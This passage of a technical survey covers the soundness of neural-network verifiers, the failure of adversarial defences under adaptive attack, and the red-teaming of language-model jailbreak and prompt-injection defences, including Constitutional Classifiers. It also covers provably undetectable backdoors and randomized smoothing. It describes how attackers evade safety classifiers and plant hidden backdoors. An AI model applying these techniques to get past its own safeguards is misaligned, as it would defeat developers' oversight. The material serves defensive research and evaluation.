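The tolerance raised the 2025 total from 62 to 495, and the number of accepted proofs fell by the same 433. In each of these cases, one tool reported a proof and another produced an input that just missed violating the property on the organisers' machine. Either tool could be right, but the tolerance counted every such case against the proof. It also swapped fifth and sixth place. Under the 2026 rules, a near miss no longer counts against a proof, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference machine also rounds, so borderline cases still depend on how it runs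 the network.

SobolBox's errors are unsurprising because it reports that a property holds if its search comes nowhere near a violation, an answer its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound". Agate's 955 errors in 2026 are probably weak evidence about its proofs, since its developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT's rise from 5 errors to 94 may reflect new problems and rules more than new bugs, because the two competition reports list the same version of the program. Vibecheck, the verifier that an AI wrote in two months, had no recorded errors.

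These counts may miss some false proofs. In 2023 the tool Marabou reported every property in a benchmark of vision transformers as proven. No other tool could refute any of these results, which later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

### Tests with known answers

A tester can catch such errors by building problems whose answers are known in advance. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester did this with SAT ReLU, the set of networks from the aircraft section that were built from random logic formulas. A tool that reports a proof for any of the 50 formulas that have a solution is wrong.

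As in Katz and colleagues' hardness proof, each network must also reject inputs between 0 and 1, because they could make an impossible formula look solvable. For example, no true-or-false value of A satisfies both "A or A or A" and "not A or not A or not A". But with A = 0.5, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so the network would count both as satisfied.

SAT ReLU is a limited test of soundness. If a tool quickly finds the solution to a solvable formula, it never runs the code that produces proofs, so a bug in that code stays hidden. The networks also have only one hidden layer of a simple type.

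Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, made the counterexamples hard to find. They generated random inputs and chose for each a nearby point, almost at a corner of the permitted set, to serve as the hidden counterexample. They then trained each network towards two conflicting goals:

1. It should misclassify the chosen points, but only by a small margin, since a larger one would make them easier for an attack to find.
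2. It should resist gradient attacks everywhere else. The training reused the attack results from the last 300 rounds, because defending against only the newest ones tended to undo earlier progress.

Finally, they ran strong attacks, including PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every counterexample the attacks could find. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In one network, a change of 0.00026 per input was enough on average to move from the counterexample back to a correct answer, while changes of up to 0.5 were allowed.

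Three of the tested tools certified properties that were false. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each wrongly certified 10 of the 20 problems with average pooling, a type of layer that replaces each small window of an image with its average. Both compute bounds with the same software library, auto_LiRPA. The library handled only windows that neither overlap nor leave gaps, and it gave wrong bounds without warning for other windows. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou certified 29 false properties of other networks, and the cause remains unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou certified no false properties.

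The shared library shows a weakness in checking tools against each other. Two verifiers that share a faulty component can agree on a false proof, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. In this case, the tests helped α,β-CROWN's own developers, some of whom had worked on the benchmark.

The design also depends on developers not knowing which properties are false. Zhou and colleagues mixed in ordinary problems so that developers could not assume every property was false, but the version in the 2025 competition came with a public note that all its properties had counterexamples.

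### Proofs that another program can check

Some verifiers don't have to be trusted, because they write out their reasoning as a proof that a small separate program, called a proof checker, accepts only if every step follows. For the network with two ReLUs and the property "y is above −0.1", the verifier would assume that the property fails, so y ≤ −0.1, and derive a contradiction in each of the two cases from the opening section. If the second ReLU is off, y is at least 0, so the assumption implies 0 ≤ −0.1. If it is on, y is at least 0.5, so the assumption implies 0.5 ≤ −0.1.

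To reach such a contradiction in a larger network, the verifier has to multiply many inequalities by suitable numbers and add them up. Farkas' lemma guarantees that these multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, but finding them is the hard part. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility, that each inequality comes from the network, and that the sum is impossible, which it can do with exact fractions.

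An exact checker would have rejected the false certificate for Zombori and colleagues' network, because the label changes in exact arithmetic. An attacker could instead build a network that is safe in exact arithmetic but unsafe when it runs with rounding. An exact checker's proof of safety would then be correct for exact arithmetic but would not apply to the network as it runs.

The main drawback of these proofs is their size, since a proof needs a contradiction for every case that the verifier discarded. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for removing facts that the verifier derived but the proof does not need. The best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer.

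A bigger problem is that each method of producing proofs works only with the verifier it was built for, and existing tools do not support abstraction, in which a verifier replaces a large network with a simpler one that includes all its behaviour. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a two-part proof for abstraction. One part shows that the property holds for the simpler network, and the other shows that the simpler network includes all the original's behaviour. This was still work in progress. The competition's organisers called mandatory proofs a longer-term goal in 2025, and Ladner and colleagues repeated this in 2026.

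Researchers can also try to prove the verifier itself correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model of the central part of the verifier VeRAPAk always finishes and works correctly. It uses Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs. The proof does not cover the interchangeable routines that VeRAPAk calls to verify or attack the network, which is where a bug like the one in auto_LiRPA would be.

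## Defences that passed attack testing and then failed

The false certificates in the previous section came from bugs and rounding, but an attack can miss a violation even if its code is flawless. The error is usually modest on small, ordinary image classifiers, where Marro and Lombardi's attacks overestimated the smallest harmful change by 2% to 4% on average. It can be much larger for a defence, meaning a system built or modified to resist attacks. In 2018, 2020 and 2025, researchers attacked a total of 34 published defences and broke or weakened 32 of them, although most of the 34 had done well in their developers' own tests.

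### Gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted that year. All nine supposedly withstood an attacker with full access to the network, but none had a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, which denies attackers a useful gradient but leaves the adversarial examples in place.

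In a simple example, a system has one input x between 0 and 1 and a safety margin of 0.5 − x, so it fails whenever x is above 0.5. The margin has a slope of −1 everywhere, so an attack that starts at x = 0 and follows the slope downhill raises x until the margin turns negative. Suppose a defence then rounds x down to two decimal places before the system uses it. The graph of the margin becomes a staircase with steps 0.01 wide. Each step is flat, so the gradient is zero and the attack stays at x = 0, where the margin is 0.5. But the system still fails for every x from 0.51 upwards, which is 49% of the range.

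A tester who knows about the rounding can recover the slope by comparing points further apart. The margin is 0.5 at x = 0 and 0.4 at x = 0.1, which again gives a slope of −1.

Several of the seven defences contained steps with no usable gradient, like this rounding. Others changed the image or the network at random on every run, so the gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next. Two passed the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control. Athalye and colleagues got around these problems by replacing the steps that had no usable gradient with smooth approximations and averaging over the randomness.

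The table shows how many images the classifiers still got right under attack, first in the developers' tests and then in the new ones.

| Defence | What it does | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Thermometer encoding alone | The same | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Discards parts of the image and rebuilds them | Over 60% | 0% |
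| PixelDefend | Replaces the image with a similar, more typical one | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing | Rescales and pads the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |

"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed random resizing, considered a stronger attack that allowed for many more of the possible random choices and dismissed it as computationally "impossible", but Athalye and colleagues later carried it out.

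Only two of the nine defences were as robust as claimed, and both used adversarial training. The standard version still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack. Adding thermometer encoding to this version made the classifier less robust, because its developers trained it against an attack that the encoding had weakened.

Gradient masking often shows in the developers' own results. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it. But in the thermometer developers' tests, a full-access attack left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples made for a different network lowered it to 67%. Other signs of masking are random sampling that finds adversarial examples a gradient attack misses, as it would in the staircase example, and an attack that still fails on some images even when it may change them without limit.

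Athalye and colleagues recommended that developers test their defences with adaptive attacks, which a tester designs after the defence is final, using full knowledge of how it works.

### Adaptive tests that were still too weak

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from major conferences and weakened every one. The table gives six results on CIFAR-10.

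| Defence | What it does | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | Combines classifiers that each learn a different yes-or-no task | 57% | Under 5% |
| Mixup inference | Blends the image with others before classifying it | 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains a separate detector for each label | 55% | 37% |
| k-Winners Take All with adversarial training | Switches off all but the strongest neurons in each layer | 50% | 0.16% |
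| ME-Net with adversarial training | Drops random pixels and reconstructs them | 50% | 32% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to disagree in their errors | 48.4% | 0% |

The k-Winners defence deliberately makes the network's output discontinuous, so a tiny change to the image can alter which neurons stay active and make the output jump. The error-correcting defence accidentally masked its gradient through a calculation that was mathematically redundant but numerically unstable.

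In other cases the attack needed more effort. The original evaluation of ensemble diversity stopped its attacks after ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%, and with 250 steps it fell to 10%. Further steps made no difference, but repeating the attack three times lowered accuracy to 7%, a different kind of attack lowered it to 5%, and repeating that one lowered it to 0%. An attack that has stopped improving can therefore still be far from the worst case.

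Asymmetrical adversarial training is a more troubling example because its developers had been careful. Tramèr and colleagues thought the developers had done everything right and at first expected the defence to survive. The mistake was in what the developers' attack maximised. To fool the system, an attack has to raise one particular detector's score above a threshold and above the other detectors' scores. The developers' attack raised the score of whichever wrong detector scored highest, even when this didn't help to change the system's answer.

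No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated. They also acknowledged that their own results share the limitation of the ones they corrected. The 37% in the table is the lowest accuracy they could reach, and a better attack might reduce it further.

### Twelve defences for language models

Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its developer forbids, such as explain how to make a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an email, web page or file, hoping that a model working for someone else will read and follow them.

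Many developers test defences against these attacks with a fixed list of known attack texts. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues consider this worse than how image classifiers were tested a decade earlier. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested twelve defences. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

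The main automated attack used a language model to write attack texts and revise them based on the results, up to 800 times. The table compares it with a standard fixed attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and calendars. Nasr and colleagues measured both rates themselves, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model using the tools. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks that model completed.

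| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | The same | 28% | 90% | 59% |
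| Protect AI | The same | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | The same | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard resisted best, but it nearly halved the number of tasks the model could complete. The fixed attack also failed every time against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no defence, while the search succeeded in 75% of cases. A developer who tested a useless defence on that model with only the fixed attack could therefore have reported a perfect score.

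The other five defences did no better. The search raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, from a reported 2% to 96%. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised warning to the prompt, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which train the model on examples of attacks. Data Sentinel, whose developers had reported that it missed almost no injections, also failed every time.

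The attacks often succeeded without any information about how the defence worked, though having it helped. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the model, the search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases without this information and in 95% with it.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with $20,000 in prizes and over 500 participants. People and the automated search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. Collectively, the participants succeeded on all 29, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because it pools many people's attempts but includes only one run of the search per combination. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

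The team left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the model plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen tasks, attacks on such a system are guaranteed to fail because the injected text arrives too late to change the plan. This guarantee is closer to a proof than to a test result, but it holds only for tasks that the model can plan in advance.

### Constitutional Classifiers

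Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have had much more testing than most defences. Anthropic trained these language models to recognise harmful content, using examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. They check what the user writes and can stop the main model mid-answer. They are mainly meant to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on nearly all harmful questions in a field such as chemical weapons.

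Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a two-month test of a prototype in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and told participants how the system was built. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). To succeed, a participant had to get answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. None of the 113 submitted reports met this standard.

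The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary requests to Anthropic's Claude, which made it too strict to use. The test didn't penalise refusals, so even a system that refused everything would have passed.

The test also depended on its oracle, the program used to decide whether an answer counted as a violation. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants had mostly exploited this program instead of the classifiers, for example by getting very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected details. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it worked because of a deployment mistake by Anthropic that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count the report, although an attacker could have exploited the mistake.

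In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's own account, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic judged borderline universal. The total effort was probably no greater than in the first test, so the number of hours a system withstands attack is a poor measure of its safety. The result does not directly contradict the earlier one, because the questions were different and Anthropic does not say whether it used the prototype or a later, less strict version.

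*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general weaknesses that attackers found in the older design during further testing, and reports how its successors performed. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that a classifier couldn't recognise it from the answer alone. The new systems therefore judge each answer together with the request. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, and a universal jailbreak is one that gets detailed answers to all eight.

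| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% |

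The third system is the clearest example of a defence that passed one search and failed another. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, but experts outside the programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

The production version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Its rate of high-risk vulnerabilities was the lowest of the four, at 0.005 per thousand queries, but that figure is based on a single discovery. If the true rate were the same as the third system's, testers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time. Even at the first system's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. These calculations treat discoveries as independent, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

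The jailbreaks make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to attackers. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of this kind on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. They expect that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

### How much a failed search is worth

These cases strengthen Kaur's argument from the opening section that a failed search can be weak evidence of safety:

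1. As Kaur argued, finding nothing counts in a system's favour only if the search would probably have succeeded against an unsafe one, and few developers report how likely that is.
2. This probability depends on the system as well as the search. A gradient attack that finds almost every adversarial example in an ordinary classifier may find none in one that masks its gradient.
3. When other researchers repeated the tests with better attacks, they usually found violations that the first search had missed.

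So unless developers have some other reason to think that their search would have succeeded, its failure should not reassure them much.

The factor of nine in Kaur's illustration comes from Bayes' rule. If d is the search's success rate on unsafe systems and f its rate on acceptable ones, finding nothing changes the odds that a system is unsafe as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

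Nasr and colleagues' competition gives a rough value for d. People had shown that all 29 combinations were vulnerable, and the automated search succeeded on 69% of them. Suppose the search never raises a false alarm (f = 0) and someone initially gives a system a 50% chance of being unsafe. If the search then finds nothing, that chance falls to about 24%. For the fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini, which never succeeded, d was close to zero, so its failure was hardly evidence of safety.

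The 69% figure is probably too high for well-defended systems, because it comes only from cases that people managed to break. The researchers who re-tested defences also didn't choose them at random. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so their thirteen successes out of thirteen may not be typical. Sometimes the original test was right, as with adversarial training in 2018.

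Defenders of red-teaming can accept the whole argument and reply that good testing makes d larger. Developers have little incentive to keep attacking their own defence once it seems to work, but an outsider paid for each success has a strong reason to continue. Anthropic has kept paying for this kind of test, and its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated system before its release. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human red-teamers full details of the defence.

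Several searches together can be much stronger than one. If each of three searches had a 69% chance of finding a violation and their failures were independent, all three would miss it only 3% of the time. But similar searches tend to fail together. Tramèr and colleagues point out that three of the many attacks originally tried on the ensemble diversity defence were nearly identical, so if one failed, the others probably would too.

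Developers could also measure d with planted flaws, much as Zhou and colleagues tested verifiers with hidden counterexamples. If red-teamers found all of 20 independently planted flaws, the binomial formula from the opening section would put d at 86% or more with 95% confidence. If the team raised no false alarms, a failed search would then reduce the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of at least seven. But this d applies only to flaws like the planted ones, and the same team may still miss flaws that training produces or a hostile developer hides.

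### Flaws that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, proves that a hostile developer can train a model with a backdoor that no efficient black-box test can detect. Red-teaming is a black-box test when the red team can run the model on any input but can't look inside it.

The proof relies on digital signatures, which websites use to show that they are genuine. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and everyone else can check the signature with a public key. Cryptographers assume that nobody can forge a signature in a feasible amount of time without the secret key. In outline, the dishonest developer does the following:

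1. Train an ordinary model.
2. Add a hidden check that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature for that message.
3. If the signature is valid, return whatever answer the developer has chosen. Otherwise, return the ordinary model's answer.

The backdoored model behaves differently from the ordinary one only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester would have to forge a signature to notice any difference. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding the backdoor by running the model. This holds for every efficient way of choosing inputs, including adaptive attacks and methods not yet invented. The chance d that testing finds this flaw is therefore practically zero, and a failed search leaves the odds that the flaw is present practically unchanged.

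Someone who could inspect the model might notice the signature check. But for certain training methods that use random features, Goldwasser and colleagues construct a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone with the model's weights and training data. Both results concern deliberate sabotage and do not imply that ordinary training creates such flaws.

A verifier would not find the signature backdoor either, because producing a counterexample would again require forging a signature. But a sound verifier could not certify the model as safe. It would run out of time and report the property as undecided, whereas a red team would report that it had found nothing wrong.

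## Randomized smoothing: guarantees for networks too large to verify exactly

Complete verifiers analyze a network as it is and run out of time if it is large. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoids this problem by changing the system to be verified. Its smoothed classifier adds different random noise to many copies of an image, runs an existing network on each copy, and returns the most common label. The noise in each pixel is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

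The method only has to run the network, so the network can have any size or design. Cohen and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. An ImageNet classifier typically has 150,528 inputs (224 × 224 pixels in three colours). In 2019, no certified method except smoothing worked on images this large. Two teams had proved weaker guarantees for smoothing before Cohen and colleagues.

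The guarantee measures a change to an image by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the inputs. A change of length 1 could turn one input from 0 to 1, or alter each of 1,000 inputs by about 8 of the 255 steps between black and white.

### From votes to a radius

Let p_A be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image closer than

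$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. If there are only two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A and the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image. An attacker who changes the image moves the whole cloud, but the new cloud still overlaps the old one. Suppose the network labels 90% of the old cloud "cat" and the rest "dog". Since we know nothing else about the network, the guarantee must hold for every function that labels 90% of the old cloud "cat". In the worst case, the boundary between the labels is flat, at right angles to the attacker's change and 1.28σ from the centre, and everything beyond it is labelled "dog". If the cloud moves a distance s towards this boundary, the share labelled "cat" falls to Φ(1.28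 − s/σ). That is 78% for s = 0.5σ and 50% for s = 1.28σ, where "cat" loses its majority.

This argument is a relaxation, because it replaces the network with every function that has the same vote shares. R can't be improved without information beyond those shares, because for any change longer than R, some function with the same shares gives a different label. The real network may well be robust to larger changes.

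### Why more samples add little

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count how often the candidate comes up.
3. Use the Clopper-Pearson formula to compute a lower limit on p_A with 99.9% confidence, and set p_B to 1 minus that limit.
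4. If the limit is above 0.5, return the label and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is 3.81σ. The table shows the radius for other numbers of copies when all of them agree.

| Noisy copies | Lower limit on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
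| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies. The samples have to rule out even a very small share of copies getting another label, because in the worst case all of those copies lie just beyond the boundary. If 1% of the copies really do get another label, extra samples add almost nothing, because the radius is already about 2.29σ with 100,000 copies and could never exceed 2.33σ.

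Large radii therefore need large σ, but the added noise makes the picture harder to recognise. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves an ImageNet picture a Euclidean distance of about 194, roughly 100 times the largest radius certifiable from 100,000 noisy copies at that noise level.

### The first results on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on noisy images. They tested it on 500 images. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the label is correct and the certified radius is at least the one listed.

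| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unchanged images | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1 |

Each certificate took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate needs fewer copies. A prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

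Smoothing also did well on small images, where other methods were available. On CIFAR-10, it certified more images than a network with certified training at all but the smallest radii, even when both used the same small architecture. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to certified training restricting the network so heavily that many of its weights become zero, whereas smoothing lets the network use its full capacity.

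### Removing the noise before classifying

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided training a special network. They passed each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures, and gave the result to an ordinary classifier. The proof still holds because it requires no assumptions about the network, so the diffusion model and classifier can be treated as a single network.

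A diffusion model normally removes noise in many small steps. Carlini and colleagues found that a single step worked better, because the standard many-step process adds details that weren't in the original picture, and the result may look more realistic but show a different object. Without smoothing, their classifier was right on 88.6% of ImageNet pictures. With smoothing, its accuracy on unchanged pictures was 82.8% for σ = 0.25, 77.1% for σ = 0.5 and 60% for σ = 1.

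Several teams improved on this in 2025:

- Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained one network to do the work of both the diffusion model and the classifier.
- Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for noise that the diffusion model removes badly and trained the classifier on the resulting pictures.
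- Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, used a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image. The guarantee holds only where that choice stays the same, so the final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii.

The table compares their certified accuracy on ImageNet. A dash means that the team did not report a figure for that radius.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
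|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Lei and colleagues | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |
| Sun and colleagues | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% | – |

Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figures, but they tested only 100 images, so their 64% could be anywhere from about 54% to 73% on a larger set. On the same 100 images, Carlini and colleagues' method certified 54% at radius 1, or 59% after extra training of the classifier.

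Most rows combine several systems, because different noise levels work best at different radii. Only Sun and colleagues' row describes a single system, which is what their method was designed to provide. But when they ran Carlini and colleagues' method with σ fixed at 0.5, it certified more images than their own method at every radius up to 1.5. It certified none at radius 2, because that noise level can't certify a radius that large with the 10,000 copies they used.

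Lei and colleagues also compared running times. With 10,000 copies, the method with one denoising step took almost four minutes per image, and a version with several steps and repeated votes took 52 minutes. A smaller version of their own network took six seconds and certified 45.2% of images at radius 1.

### Certificates from a single run

A different kind of guarantee needs no sampling. If the safety margin can change by at most L times the length of any change to the image, where L is called a Lipschitz constant, then a margin of m guarantees the label within a radius of m/L. The review *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that a classifier with a known constant can be certified by running it once. Nearly all standard layers have such a constant (attention layers are an exception), but the developer has to design the network so that the radii are large enough to be useful.

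In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters for ImageNet. At radius 1, these networks improved certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points over earlier Lipschitz networks. Smoothing is therefore no longer the only certified method that works on ImageNet. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), however, smoothing still scales further than exact certificates and gives better certified accuracy.

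Approximating the effect of the noise can also save time. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times as fast as ordinary smoothing, with higher certified accuracy. The method traces the noise through a linear approximation of the network around each image, so its certificates depend on how accurate that approximation is.

### What the guarantee covers

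The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. An operator who certifies an image but then runs the original network once to save time has no guarantee. The certificate also guarantees only that the label is stable, not that it is correct.

At 99.9% confidence, up to 1,000 of every million certificates could be false. The guarantee is still stronger than a bound from random test inputs, because the randomness is in the noise that the verifier adds. The 99.9% confidence therefore holds for any image, including one an attacker has chosen, as long as the attacker can't predict the noise.

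Random tests would miss the narrow dip from the opening section, but an attacker could hit it every time. With smoothing noise of σ = 0.1, at most one noisy copy in 25,000 would land in the dip, wherever the attacker placed the input. The dip would therefore have almost no effect on the vote, even though smoothing doesn't find it.

An attacker can still make the classifier abstain most of the time by moving an image, within the certified radius, to a point where the vote is nearly tied.

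### Small changes to every pixel

The verifiers in earlier sections mostly limited the largest change to any one pixel. Smoothing is much less suited to this measure. If all d inputs change by ε, the Euclidean length of the change is ε√d, so a Euclidean radius of R guarantees only ε = R/√d. For ImageNet, √d is about 388, so a radius of 1 allows each pixel to change by 0.0026, less than one of the 255 steps. A limit of 8/255 would need a radius of 12.2, far beyond any in the table.

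Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, asked whether another kind of noise would do better. They considered the whole family of measures (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), where δᵢ is the change to input i. Setting p = 2 gives the Euclidean length, and as p grows the measure approaches the largest single change. For p of 2 or more, normal noise certifies a radius of

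$$r_p = \frac{R}{d^{\,1/2 - 1/p}}$$

If the noise is drawn independently for each of the d input values from one symmetric, continuous distribution, the certified radius provably shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. The proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of the input values. Most of the noise cancels out in this sum, so it changes the sum by only about σ√d, but an attacker who raises every value by ε changes the sum by εd. The attacker therefore needs an ε of only about σ/√d to overcome the noise. With uniform noise, the radius shrinks even faster, in proportion to 1/d.

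These results hold for a fixed σ. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger versions of an image tolerate more noise, because averaging neighbouring pixels leaves the object recognisable. That could in principle offset the loss, but the ImageNet results above use a σ of at most 1.

On small images, smoothing can compete if the limit is tight. For CIFAR-10, √d is 55, so a limit of 2/255 requires a Euclidean radius of 0.43. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of the test images at radius 0.5, compared with 66.04% at 2/255 for the best certified network in the 2026 verifier competition. Their classifier was also more accurate on unchanged images (91.2% against 83.5%), although it was trained on extra data. At 8/255, the required radius is 1.74. Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% of images at radius 1.75, while certified training reached 35.5%.

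### Erasing parts of a prompt

A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and one can't add 0.3 to a token. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) gives this as the reason smoothing with Gaussian noise does not carry over directly to prompts.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, erase tokens instead. Their method, erase-and-check, protects against attackers who add a string of tokens to a harmful request so that a safety filter no longer recognises it. In the simplest case, the string comes at the end:

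1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to a maximum of d tokens.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

If the attacker added at most d tokens, one version is exactly the original request. A filter that flags the original will therefore always catch the attack, whatever tokens were added. If the filter always gives the same answer to the same text, this guarantee involves no sampling error.

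The certified detection rate is the filter's detection rate on harmful requests without an attack. It was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model the team trained for the purpose. The 100% figure comes from only 120 requests, so by the binomial formula the true rate could be as low as 97.5%.

A filter that flagged every prompt would also score 100%, so false alarms matter as much as the certificate. The team measured the false-alarm rate but did not certify it. When erasing up to 20 tokens from the end of a prompt, the Llama 2 version accepted 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version accepted 98%.

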